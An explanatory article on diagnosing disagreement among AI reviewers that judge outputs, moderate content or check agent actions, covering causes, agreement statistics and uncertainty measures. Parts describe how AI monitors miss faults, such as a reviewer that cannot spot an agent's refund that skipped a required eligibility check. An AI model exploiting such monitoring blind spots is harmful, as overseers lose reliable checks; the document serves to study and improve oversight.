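# Telling apart the causes of disagreement among AI reviewers before escalating to humans

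## What is a disagreement between AI reviewers, and what can cause it?

An AI reviewer is a language model that reads a case, applies written instructions to it and returns a verdict. The case may be another model's answer, an online comment or an action a software agent is about to take. Organisations use AI reviewers because reviewing every case by hand would be too slow and expensive. They often run several reviewers on the same case and send it to a human when the verdicts differ. Sending a case to a human is called escalation.

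A human who sees only a split vote knows that something is unsettled, but not what. The instructions may be unclear, a fact may be missing, the reviewers may weigh two legitimate aims differently, or one of them may have made a mistake. Each cause needs its own response, and some do not need a human at all, so it matters how well software can tell them apart before a person has to look.

### What AI reviewers do

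Researchers began using large language models (LLMs) as judges to score other models' output at scale, and the usual name for this is still "LLM-as-a-judge". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) applies the term more broadly, to any model that assesses content against a rubric or policy, and lists current proposals to use such models for refereeing scientific papers, grading students, screening job applicants, flagging hate speech, and labelling data for social scientists.

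Content moderation is the clearest example of how written instructions affect a reviewer's verdict. Older moderation classifiers learned from thousands of labelled examples without being given the policy behind the labels. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) take a policy and a piece of content, and return a conclusion with the reasoning behind it. A gaming forum can write its own policy on posts about cheating and revise it without retraining the model. But any gap in the policy leaves the reviewer with less guidance.

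Other reviewers check what agents do. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), most Claude Code plans now default to an automated check on each action instead of asking the user for approval. Checks can also come afterwards. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated support desk with a written refund procedure, planted faults in correct runs and tested whether AI reviewers found them. Some reviewers saw every step, while one saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. That reviewer could not tell a refund that skipped the required eligibility check from a proper one, because both ended in the same reply.

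Rubric, policy, codebook and operating procedure all do the same work here, and "the rule" will stand for any of them.

A panel is a set of verdicts on the same case, and there are two ways to get one. The operator can ask different models, usually out of concern that a single judge can be idiosyncratic, as *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) notes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used nine models from seven developers. Or the operator can ask one model repeatedly, with some randomness in how it generates text, and take the majority verdict, as Mohammadi did with three runs of a single model. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used both methods to check its own scoring, rerunning its main reviewer and adding a second one from another company. Because runs of one model share their training, a split among them shows at least that the model's verdict on this case is unstable,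 whereas different models can disagree even when each one is stable.

Operators often handle a split quite crudely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends majority vote and, for three judges, treats a unanimous verdict as high confidence, a 2–1 split as medium and a three-way split as low. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), six models judged whether cited sources were relevant and supported the claims attached to them, and a human settled the 378 cases on which they differed. A single model dissented in 44% of these cases, and only 12% were evenly split. In 29%, at least one model gave half a point on a yes-or-no rubric, so at least some of the disagreement came from how the models used the scale and not from the citations.

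### Four splits that look the same

In this invented example, a company's support agent handles refunds, and five AI reviewers check each one against the company's rules. One rule requires a manager's approval for refunds above €100. The panel splits 3–2 four times in a single day.

(a) The agent refunds €95 for an item plus €10 for shipping, with no approval. Three reviewers count the full €105 and report a violation. Two count only the item and report none. All five have the facts right, but the rule does not make clear whether shipping counts. A rule is underspecified when it allows two or more defensible readings of a case or does not cover it. The remedy is to rewrite the rule. If a human only decides this refund, the same disagreement can recur on the next order that includes shipping.

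*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) reports a very similar case from the marking of Thai bar-exam essays. Three human examiners and three language models agreed on which legal citation a candidate had failed to name, but they disagreed on which band of marks such an answer deserved, which the marking regulation does not specify. On all three contested marks, one examiner applied a strict reading, the other two applied a generous one, and the models' marks fell in between.

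(b) The refund is €140, and the transcript breaks off before any approval would appear. Three reviewers report a violation because they see no approval, while two let it pass because they see no proof that approval was absent. They disagree because of missing evidence, since the verdict depends on a fact that nobody showed them. The remedy is to fetch the rest of the transcript or check the approval log. A human who receives the same incomplete transcript would also have to guess.

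(c) A bereaved customer asks for a refund after the deadline. The agent grants it, although it has refused other customers who were equally late. The applicable rule calls for both compassion and equal treatment. Three reviewers accept the refund and two object. They agree on the facts and on what the rule's two aims are, but they weigh those aims differently, so this is a value disagreement. The remedy is to ask whoever has authority over that choice, perhaps the head of customer policy, because any other employee would only add another opinion. One could also call the rule incomplete, since it doesn't rank the two aims, which makes this case hard to separate from case (a). *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) uses the term "silent value completion" for a reviewer returning a firm verdict under such a rule without declaring the premise it had to add.

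(d) The refund is €140 and the manager's approval is on record. Three reviewers find the approval and two overlook it. The verdicts of those two are reviewer errors, because neither the rule nor the available evidence supports them. Correcting or discarding them resolves the disagreement without changing the rule, searching for documents or consulting the head of policy.

In (d) the majority happens to be right. If three reviewers had overlooked the approval, the vote would have been 3–2 the other way, and if all five had, there would have been no disagreement to investigate. Such shared errors do occur. Kohli had nine models decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. On 51 items all nine models contradicted the human majority, whereas independent mistakes would have produced fewer than one such item.

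### Where the four causes come from

The list of causes predates AI reviewers and comes from research on human annotators, the people who label data for training and testing machine-learning systems. The standard procedure was to have several people label the same item, treat low agreement as a sign of poor work, and accept the majority label as correct.

Aroyo and Welty (2015), in *Truth Is a Lie*, criticized that procedure using data from medical texts. They asked annotators how two terms in a sentence were related. Everyone agreed on a sentence stating that antibiotics are the first-line treatment for typhus, but they split on one stating that DDT was used in the Second World War to control the insects that carry typhus, when antibiotics were in short supply. A reader has to read that second sentence fairly closely to conclude that antibiotics treat the disease. The split measured how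 clearly the sentence expressed the relation. Aroyo and Welty wrote that disagreement is "not noise but signal", though they acknowledged that it can come from a vague sentence, a vague category or a careless worker.

They also warned against trying to resolve every disagreement by writing more rules. In their experience, more precise guidelines removed disagreement but did not improve the labels, because annotators had to make choices they might not have thought valid. For example, one set of guidelines told annotators to assume that geographic relations are static, so Monica Lewinsky counted as located in Washington in a sentence about her leaving to get away from the city.

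Plank (2022), in *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation*, proposed the term "human label variation" for plausible differences in labels, as distinct from errors such as slips of attention. Plank preferred "variation" because "disagreement" suggests that the views cannot all be valid, and described separating errors from plausible variation in practice as an open challenge. Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026), in *The Consensus Trap*, reviewed 346 papers from 2020 to 2025 and concluded that annotation practice still tends to treat disagreement as noise to remove.

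*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) cites Aroyo and Welty for three causes of disagreement among annotators. The task may be ambiguous, as when annotators must decide whether "Berlin" in "Berlin decided" is a place or an organisation. The input may lack information needed for a verdict, such as who wrote a slur that members of the insulted group have reclaimed. Or the annotators may differ in background and experience. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a later scheme by Sandri and colleagues (2023) that lists sloppy annotation, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity, with subjectivity the most common in offensive-language data.

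*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) pairs causes of disagreement with remedies most fully. It draws on a review of 132 publications and interviews with ten people from annotation teams. Four of its five sources of disagreement correspond to the refund cases.

| Cause | Refund case | Term in Harvey and colleagues | Remedies they list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified rule | (a) shipping | Ambiguity | Improve the instructions, refine the categories |
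| Missing evidence | (b) broken transcript | Impossibility | Reprocess the data or filter it out |
| Value disagreement | (c) late refund | Subjectivity | Improve the instructions, refine the categories |
| Reviewer error | (d) overlooked approval | Error | Retrain, advise or remove annotators |

Their remedies suit people who build datasets, and two of them don't fully apply here. A dataset builder can drop an item that nobody can label, but a company still has to answer its customer. Better instructions can resolve a value disagreement only after somebody with the authority to choose has decided between compassion and equal treatment. The fifth source of disagreement is the annotator's identity, for instance when an AI model supplies labels for a task meant to collect human preferences. Every member of an all-AI panel has that defect, so it need not cause a split.

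Choosing the wrong remedy for disagreement can do harm. Harvey and colleagues cite research by Zhang and colleagues (2025) on managers who treated low agreement as proof of error, rejected the work of many annotators and therefore didn't pay them. Low agreement among so many annotators more likely meant that the task was ambiguous or impossible, which firing them would not fix.

### When causes combine

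A disagreement can have more than one cause, and resolving one can make another irrelevant or expose it. Suppose a refund of €95 plus €10 shipping comes with a transcript that breaks off, and the rule doesn't make clear whether shipping counts toward the amount. If the approval log shows that a manager consented, the refund is in order whether or not shipping counts. If the log shows no consent, the decision depends on whether shipping counts. Reviewers in a minority may also have dissented for unrelated reasons, one because it left out shipping and another because it misread the amount.

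Real annotation data contain such mixtures. For *ToxiREX* (2026), annotators of toxic online comments reviewed their disagreements and recorded the cause of each. They had initially given identical answers on 34% to 82% of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and set aside differences where both answers were right, agreement was at least 72% on every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators had understood the comment differently. Some disagreements were partly subjective and partly due to error, so they needed both labels.

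Whether reviewers split on a case can also depend on how the question is asked. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 students assess 720 pairs of chatbot replies in two ways, first rating each reply alone and then choosing the better of two. Overall agreement was similar in both formats, but the strongly disputed items were mostly different, with an overlap score of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, even though the students and texts were the same. It therefore seems safer to look for the cause of a split in the combination of case, rule and reviewers than to label certain cases as inherently ambiguous.

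### Measuring a split

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of reviewer pairs that gave the same verdict. Five reviewers form ten pairs. In a 3–2 split, the majority contains three agreeing pairs and the minority contains one, so raw agreement is 4/10 = 0.4. A 4–1 split gives 6/10 = 0.6.

If a share p of reviewers chose one of two verdicts, the Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). It is 0 when everyone agrees, 0.48 for a 3–2 split (2 × 0.6 × 0.4), and 0.5 when the panel divides evenly. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, computed it for 13 models that labelled political texts. In the seven studies where human coders were more consistent, the average was 0.075 on texts the humans had labelled unanimously and 0.250 on texts they had disagreed on.

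Entropy measures the same spread in bits. It is the sum of each verdict's share times the base-2 logarithm of that share, with the sign reversed. A 3–2 split gives −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) ≈ 0.97 bits, and a 4–1 split gives about 0.72. The maximum is 1 bit with two possible verdicts and about 1.58 with three. The four refund cases score the same on all of these measures, even though their disagreements have different causes.

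Raw agreement can be high by chance when one verdict is much more common than the other. Reviewers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time even if they ignore the cases. Chance-corrected measures subtract the agreement that the overall mix of verdicts would produce by chance. Cohen's kappa does this for two reviewers and Fleiss' kappa for a whole panel. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a test of advertising in chatbot answers, reports both for its eight AI judges, with Cohen's kappa computed for each of the 28 pairs.

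Fleiss' kappa is (P − E) / (1 − E), where P is the average raw agreement across a batch of cases and E is the agreement expected by chance. E is the sum of the squares of each verdict's share of all votes. For example, five reviewers judge ten refunds. They all agree on the six clear ones and split three to two on each of the four disputed ones, where they cast ten votes for "violation" and ten against. Average raw agreement is (6 × 1 + 4 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.76. If three of the clear cases are violations and three are not, the 50 votes divide evenly, so E is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 and kappa is 0.26/0.5 = 0.52. If none of the clear cases is a violation, only ten of the 50 votes are for "violation", so E rises to 0.2² + 0.8² = 0.68 and kappa falls to 0.08/0.32 = 0.25.

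Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Observed disagreement in both batches is 1 − 0.76 = 0.24. Expected disagreement is the probability that two votes drawn at random from all 50, without replacement, do not match. With 25 votes on each side, it is (2 × 25 × 25) / (50 × 49) ≈ 0.51, and with 10 against 40, it is about 0.33.

| Batch of ten refunds | Votes for "violation" | Raw agreement | Fleiss' kappa | Krippendorff's alpha |
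|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three of the six clear cases are violations | 25 of 50 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| None of the clear cases is a violation | 10 of 50 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

For both measures, 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and negative values mean less agreement than chance. Alpha can also account for how far apart two verdicts are on an ordered scale, which is why Dsouza and Kovatchev chose it over Fleiss' kappa when they pooled four scores per item.

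A lopsided mix of labels can lower chance-corrected agreement in real tasks, even when raw agreement is high. In four of the 14 political-science tasks that Nakamura and colleagues repeated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. Their human coders agreed on more than 85% of pairs in those tasks, yet alpha stayed below 0.45. *Judging the Judges* (2024) found the same gap between raw and chance-corrected agreement when comparing an AI judge with human annotators: Llama-3 8B matched them well over 80% of the time but scored only 59 out of 100 on Scott's pi, another chance-corrected measure. A panel that screens for rare violations will usually have this gap too. Fixed thresholds are therefore somewhat suspect. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* accepts a judge as reliable if its kappa with human annotators exceeds 0.6 and its raw agreement with them exceeds 80%, but Harvey and colleagues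 note that researchers haven't settled on what counts as a good value.

### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Machine learning research also distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty about an answer. Aleatoric uncertainty is variation in the correct answers themselves, which more information about the same case does not remove. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of information, so more information can reduce it.

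The disagreements over the overlooked approval in case (d) and the broken transcript in (b) are both epistemic. In (b), the missing pages would settle the matter. The disagreement over the late refund in (c) is aleatoric as long as nobody with authority has chosen between the two aims, because people who knew everything about the customer could still disagree. The disagreement over the shipping charge in (a) is also aleatoric, in that no further fact about the refund would resolve it, although adding one sentence to the rule would. Each term therefore covers two causes with different remedies.

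Authors also apply the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" differently. In the moderation system described in *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026), the model can answer "yes", "no", "inconclusive evidence" or "inconclusive definition". Cases with too little evidence go to senior human reviewers, while cases that the policy does not cover lead to a policy change or more training for the model. The paper calls the lack of evidence aleatoric and the gap in the policy epistemic, the reverse of the usage here. This makes sense if the model's input is fixed, because training cannot restore a missing transcript. If someone can still obtain the transcript, the doubt is epistemic.

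## What can the pattern of votes show about the cause?

A single 3–2 vote doesn't show whether the same reviewers would vote the same way again. An operator can find out by running each reviewer several times on the same case. Each model may give different verdicts across runs, or it may repeat the same verdict while other models consistently give a different one. Software can distinguish these patterns from the verdicts alone, so this is a natural first check when looking for the cause of a split.

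### Wavering models and steady models

Suppose three models each review the €105 refund many times. In one scenario, every model returns "breach" in half of its runs. In another, two models always return "breach" and the third never does. With one run per model, the second scenario always produces a 2–1 vote, and the first produces one three times out of four. The operator therefore can't tell from a single 2–1 vote which scenario applies.

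Repeated runs can. The entropy of the votes splits into two parts:

H(average vote) = average H(each model) + mutual information

The operator calculates the left side by averaging the models' shares of "breach" votes and taking the entropy of the result. The first term on the right is the average of the entropies of each model's own runs. The remainder is the mutual information between the vote and the model's identity, which measures how much one learns about a vote, on average, from knowing which model cast it.

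If each model votes "breach" in half its runs, the average vote is one half, with an entropy of 1 bit. Each model's own entropy is also 1 bit, so the mutual information is 0, and knowing which model cast a vote doesn't help predict it. If two models always vote "breach" and one never does, the average vote is two thirds, with an entropy of 0.918 bits. Each model's own entropy is 0, so all 0.918 bits are mutual information. Most panels presumably fall between these extremes, like the one in the last row below.

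| Share of each model's runs that return "breach" | Entropy of the average vote | Average entropy of each model | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50%, 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 100%, 100%, 0% | 0.918 | 0 | 0.918 |
| 90%, 90%, 30% | 0.881 | 0.606 | 0.275 |

The calculation needs several runs per model. With only one, each model's own entropy comes out as 0, and the formula counts all the disagreement as mutual information even if every model votes at random. With five runs each, the error is smaller, but three models voting 50/50 at random would still show about 0.12 bits of mutual information on average, when the true figure is 0. So a small amount of mutual information from a handful of runs is weak evidence that the models really differ.

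### How much reviewers waver

*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how often AI reviewers contradict themselves. Three open-weight models each judged the same prompts three times with the same settings. In one task they judged whether a summary was factually consistent with its article, and in another they picked the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. On both tasks, the agreement between each model's runs, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell below 0.8, a common threshold for good agreement. Even the steadiest model, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the conversation pairs.

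| Model | Alpha, summaries | Alpha, conversations | Accuracy on summaries, one run | Majority of three runs | Sampling off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

The last three columns compare the models' verdicts with human labels, giving equal weight to consistent and inconsistent summaries. Taking the majority of three runs helped a little. Switching off sampling, so that the model always picks its most likely next word, made the verdicts repeatable but slightly less accurate than a typical single run. It also hides how much a verdict would vary between sampled runs, which an operator might want to know. A model that would return "breach" in 55% of sampled runs may then return it every time, just like a model that would return it in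 all of them.

Commercial services don't guarantee identical verdicts even with randomness set to zero. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, used this setting to run four models ten times each on the same comparisons of chatbot answers. The rate at which verdicts flipped between runs ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to nearly 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. The instability was therefore concentrated in a minority of close cases, and panels probably split on those cases too.

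Differences between models can be larger than this. *MÖVE* (2026), a German benchmark for public-sector uses of language models, had three judges score the same outputs. The standard deviation between judges was 0.100 to 0.221, depending on which quality they were scoring, compared with 0.043 to 0.054 between ten runs of one judge. Some of this gap arises because some judges are stricter than others. When scoring whether answers were faithful to their sources, Mistral Large 3 gave an average of 0.898 and GPT-4o mini 0.823. A model that is usually strict adds to mutual information on every borderline case, so it makes sense to check how a dissenting model usually votes before interpreting its dissent on a particular refund.

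That ratio won't hold everywhere. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), 44.7% of the variance in judges' scores came from repeated runs on the same question and 55.3% from differences between questions. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) compares scores from seven providers' models and attributes an average of 34.4% of the variation to the texts themselves. The rest includes a residual that mixes random noise with consistent differences in how particular models score particular texts. To separate those two, an operator has to run each model more than once on the same text.

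Noise between runs matters less for averages over many cases. In Ayyagari's experiment, Gemini's ranking of ten chatbots stayed largely the same across all ten runs. But on one benchmark, Gemini and the two Claude Sonnet judges ordered 18% to 29% of chatbot pairs differently from each other. Noise doesn't cancel out, however, in a single case such as a customer's refund.

### Why neither part names a cause

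The usual interpretation treats the models' average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic uncertainty. It comes from work on ensembles, sets of models that could all plausibly have resulted from the same training data. When such models disagree, the data don't determine the answer, and more data should reduce the disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, write out the same formula for a panel of content moderators and point out that it then treats every disagreement as something a better model would resolve. Moderators may also disagree because they rank values differently or lack context, and the formula can't distinguish these causes because it uses only their verdicts.

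In the four refund cases, every cause can produce either pattern of votes, so the pattern does little to narrow down the cause. In the shipping case, a model may include shipping in some runs and leave it out in others, which produces high entropy within the model. If each model instead applies the same reading of the rule in every run, the whole split is mutual information. A model may overlook a recorded approval occasionally in a long transcript, or every time because it always skips attachments. When the transcript breaks off, one model may guess anew in each run while another always treats the case as a breach. A model may favor compassion in some runs and equal treatment in others, or each model on the panel may consistently favor one of the two.

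Comparing models can still reveal errors that rerunning one model would miss. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues tested this in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026), using five small models on ten tasks, including factual questions, translation and summaries. They measured how similar in meaning a model's answers were to each other and to the other models' answers. Among the 5% of answers on which a model was most consistent with itself, the other models' answers differed more from the wrong answers than from the right ones.

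They also tested larger models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and scored each measure by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer receives a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Adding disagreement between models to disagreement among a model's own answers raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

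The method has two limitations. Models with similar training can make the same error, so they don't disagree. And when a task has many acceptable answers, as summarization does, models give different answers even when all of them are correct. Hamidieh and colleagues found that disagreement between models predicted errors best on datasets where the models tended to get the same questions right.

### One right answer or several

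Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the number of right answers matters so much. They compare two distributions. One, p, is the model's distribution over possible answers. The other, p\*, is the true distribution over correct answers, which puts everything on one answer if only one is right. For a refund, p\* could be the share of fully informed decision-makers who would call it a breach. Total uncertainty is the cross-entropy between the two, and it splits as follows:

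CE(p\*, p) = H(p\*) + KL(p\*‖p)

Tomov and colleagues call H(p\*), the entropy of the correct answers themselves, aleatoric uncertainty. They call KL(p\*‖p) epistemic uncertainty. This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's distribution is from the true one and is 0 only when the two match. Unlike the earlier formula, this one uses the true distribution, so nobody can compute it from votes alone.

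Take a panel that votes 60% "breach" and 40% "no breach", and treat its vote as p. The size of its error depends entirely on p\*:

| What is correct | H(p\*), bits | KL(p\*‖p), bits |
|---|---|---|
| Only "breach" | 0 | 0.74 |
| Only "no breach" | 0 | 1.32 |
| "Breach" for 60% of informed decision-makers, "no breach" for 40% | 0.97 | 0 |

When there is only one right answer, the model's error, measured by the divergence, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives that answer. High entropy means the model spreads its probability widely, so no answer, including the right one, can have a large share, and the error must be high. On a 60–40 vote, for example, the right verdict has a share of at most 0.6, so the error is at least 0.74 bits.

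Low entropy offers a weaker assurance, because the answer with nearly all the probability could be wrong. But a model that performs well on average can't be confidently wrong very often, and Tomov and colleagues use its average loss to bound how often it is. Their argument extends to ensembles. Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average vote, so high mutual information implies high entropy, and when there is only one right answer, high entropy implies high error. This would explain why both measures have done well on quiz questions.

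The guarantees disappear when there are several right answers. Tomov and colleagues prove that for any predicted distribution over K answers, the model's error could be 0 or at least log K, depending on the correct distribution. The error is 0 if the correct distribution equals the prediction. It is at least log K if the only right answer is the one the model considers least likely, because the model can't give that answer a probability above 1/K. A score computed from the prediction alone is the same in both cases, so no such score can separate the model's error from a real spread in the correct answers.

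An ensemble doesn't solve the problem. One of their example questions asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes. Metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all valid answers. Suppose three models each name a different one in every run. Each model is certain and all of them disagree, so mutual information reaches its maximum of log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, which is usually taken to mean that the models are deeply ignorant. But if the three answers are equally correct, the average vote gives each a third and matches the truth exactly, so the ensemble's error is 0. Each model alone still has a large error, because it leaves out two valid answers. Three models that each settle on a different defensible reading of a refund rule would produce the same pattern.

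The proof shows that either truth is possible for a given vote, but not that the two are equally common. An operator who knows that a task nearly always has one right verdict, such as checking whether an approval is on record, can reasonably treat a split as a sign of error. But this knowledge comes from the task, and in a new disputed case the operator often doesn't know whether there is one right verdict.

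Tomov and colleagues also limit their argument to questions that have several right answers no matter how clearly they are worded. If a question is only underspecified, someone can clarify it and ask again. A method called input clarification ensembling builds on this idea.

### Tests with several right answers

To see how much this matters in practice, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known distribution of correct answers. They estimated the distribution from how often English Wikipedia mentions each fact. For the question "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?", they found 31 mentions for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, so the target was 35%, 36% and 29%. They built two such datasets, with 468 and 2,553 questions, and tested six models. They scored each measure by the probability that it correctly ranks two questions by the model's true error, so 0.5 again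 means guessing.

The mutual information of a three-model ensemble scored 0.85–0.87 on TriviaQA, which the researchers treated as having one right answer per question, but 0.50–0.60 on the two new datasets. Semantic entropy, which groups one model's sampled answers by meaning and measures their spread, fell from 0.73–0.91 to 0.52–0.67. On the questions with the widest spread of correct answers, many measures wrongly gave higher values to questions on which the model had less error.

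This standard is demanding, though. A model that always answers "oxygen" is right every time, yet it counts as far from the target distribution because it never mentions heat or fuel. Operators want to know whether a given verdict is defensible, and few would expect reviewers to reproduce a distribution like that.

*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024) used a more lenient test and got more encouraging results. It used 2,042 new or adapted questions that require several answers, such as naming the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*, and counted each answer as right if it was on the list. On general-knowledge questions, entropy predicted errors for Mistral 7B about as well with several answers as with one (AUROC 0.69 for both). For Qwen1.5 7B, the AUROC fell from 0.72 to 0.64. Consistency between repeated responses also remained useful. The pattern of answers still seems to help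 predict errors when several answers are right, but less reliably, and with large differences between models.

Neither study separated disagreement caused by several right answers from disagreement caused by an unclear question. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin et al., 2026) did so with 539 sets of three related questions, built from general-knowledge questions in *MAQA*. The first question in each set has one right answer, so uncertainty about it should come from gaps in the model's knowledge. The second has several right answers and accepts any of them, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." GPT-5 made the third question ambiguous by removing a necessary detail from the first. For example, a question about the first club to win three named European cups might refer instead to "all three of those tournaments" without naming them. Human annotators checked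 the questions and rewrote many of the ambiguous ones.

Goloburda and colleagues then tested 20 uncertainty measures on three models. Some measures use the probabilities the model gives to its words, some use the consistency of repeated answers, some combine the two, and some ask the model how confident it is. They scored each measure by its prediction rejection ratio, which shows how quickly accuracy improves as one discards the most uncertain answers. Discarding at random scores 0, and discarding in the ideal order scores 1. The table gives the best type of measure and its score.

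| Questions | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer | Combined, 0.74 | Combined, 0.62 | Combined, 0.58 |
| Several right answers | Probability, 0.64 | Combined, 0.50 | Probability, 0.57 |
| One right answer, mixed with ambiguous questions | Combined, 0.66 | Consistency, 0.53 | Stated confidence, 0.56 |
| All three kinds | Consistency, 0.55 | Consistency, 0.56 | Consistency, 0.50 |

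The best measure changed with the source of uncertainty, so an operator would have to know the source to choose the measure. Some of the differences between measures were very small, so the exact ranking doesn't mean much. But an individual measure can do much worse when the source changes. The measure that scored best for Llama on questions with one right answer fell from 0.74 to 0.53 on questions with several.

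The ambiguous questions also show why an unclear rule may not show up in one model's votes. The right response was to ask for clarification, but Llama did so in only 3.5% of cases, Qwen in 0.7% and Gemma never. The prompt probably contributed, since it told the models to provide only the answer. Some models also picked the same interpretation in every run, so their answers looked consistent. A reviewer that settles on one reading of the shipping rule without saying so would vote just as consistently, and rerunning it would not reveal the other reading.

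### Can software detect the ambiguity and correct for it?

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026), in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to estimate how ambiguous a question is and adjust the uncertainty score to account for it. They first confirmed that error rates rose strongly with semantic entropy on clear questions but were similar at low and high entropy on ambiguous ones.

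They then trained a classifier to predict the probability that a question is ambiguous, and used that probability in two ways. One method uses it to weight two error predictors, one for clear questions and one for ambiguous ones. The other uses it to adjust the score of a single error predictor. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" can mean the total of 256 or the 21 before the difficulty stops rising. Their baseline, which used only semantic entropy, gave the model's answer a 73.8% chance of being wrong. The adjustment lowered this to 0.0%, and the answer was in fact acceptable.

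The improvement was fairly consistent across models and measures. For Qwen3 14B on AmbigQA, a dataset in which human annotators marked ambiguous questions, the blended version raised the prediction rejection ratio of semantic entropy from 0.42 to 0.51. With all six uncertainty measures combined, the gain was much smaller, from 0.555 to 0.571.

The classifier was weak at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones, with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.73 on AmbigQA, depending on the model, and about 0.62 on TriviaQA. It gave the Pac-Man question a 53% probability of being ambiguous and gave a question about the number of lines in a sonnet a 44% probability.

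The results for individual features bear most directly on what votes can show. For Llama 3.1 8B on AmbigQA, the number of distinct answers, their entropy and most other summaries of the model's repeated answers each reached an AUROC of only about 0.54, barely better than guessing. The model's internal activations reached 0.71 to 0.73, but an operator who rents a model through a commercial service usually can't see them.

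It is also not entirely clear why the adjustment works. When Staliūnaitė and colleagues replaced the classifier's guess with the human annotators' labels, semantic entropy improved only to 0.47, less than with the guess. They suggest that a graded probability is more useful than a yes-or-no label. The classifier's output may also carry other information about likely errors, in which case part of the gain doesn't come from detecting ambiguity.

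All of these tests used question answering, where a model can give many different answers. Wawer and Chudziak studied moderation verdicts, which are either "keep" or "remove". They ran one model under five prompts, each stressing a different concern such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, on 1,000 comments from a hate-speech dataset. They checked whether the votes could identify the comments that human annotators disagreed on most. The entropy of the five votes reached an AUROC of 0.66. Adding a measure of how similar the five written justifications were raised it to 0.72.

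That modest gain helps to find contested comments but doesn't explain why people contest them. In one example, a comment accused "these people" of destroying everything "we" had built. The prompts focused on harm and community norms led to "remove", while those focused on free expression and the law led to "keep". The split looks like a conflict of values, but missing context may also have contributed because, as Wawer and Chudziak point out, nobody could tell from the comment who "these people" were.

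### Two labels for four causes

If the pattern of votes can't identify the cause of a disagreement, calling it "aleatoric" or "epistemic" can't either. Bachar and colleagues define these terms in their own way, as do others.

| Source | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| Tomov and colleagues | Several right answers that no clarification would narrow down | Distance between the model's answers and the correct distribution |
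| Staliūnaitė and colleagues | Ambiguous questions, conflicting evidence | The model's lack of knowledge or capacity |
| Hamidieh and colleagues | A model's inconsistency with itself | Its divergence from other models |
| Bachar and colleagues | Missing evidence | A gap in the policy |

Staliūnaitė and colleagues would call the uncertainty from an unclear refund rule aleatoric, because they count unclear input as part of the data, while Bachar and colleagues would call it epistemic. Under Hamidieh and colleagues' definitions it could be either, depending on whether each model's answers vary between readings of the rule or stick to one. If an operator sends all "epistemic" cases to the people who write the policy, the cases they receive will therefore depend on which paper the software follows.

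*The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also considers the two-way split too crude for language models. It proposes four sources of uncertainty: the input, the model's parameters, the probabilities the model gives to each next word, and the procedure that picks words from those probabilities. This may help engineers find where in the model the variation arises. But the input category includes both ambiguous and incomplete inputs, so it would group the unclear shipping rule with the broken transcript, even though they need different remedies.

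## How can one tell that the instructions are at fault?

An operator who suspects that an unclear rule caused a split can't confirm it from the votes alone. The basic test is to clarify the rule, change nothing else, and rerun the same reviewers on the same case to see whether they now agree.

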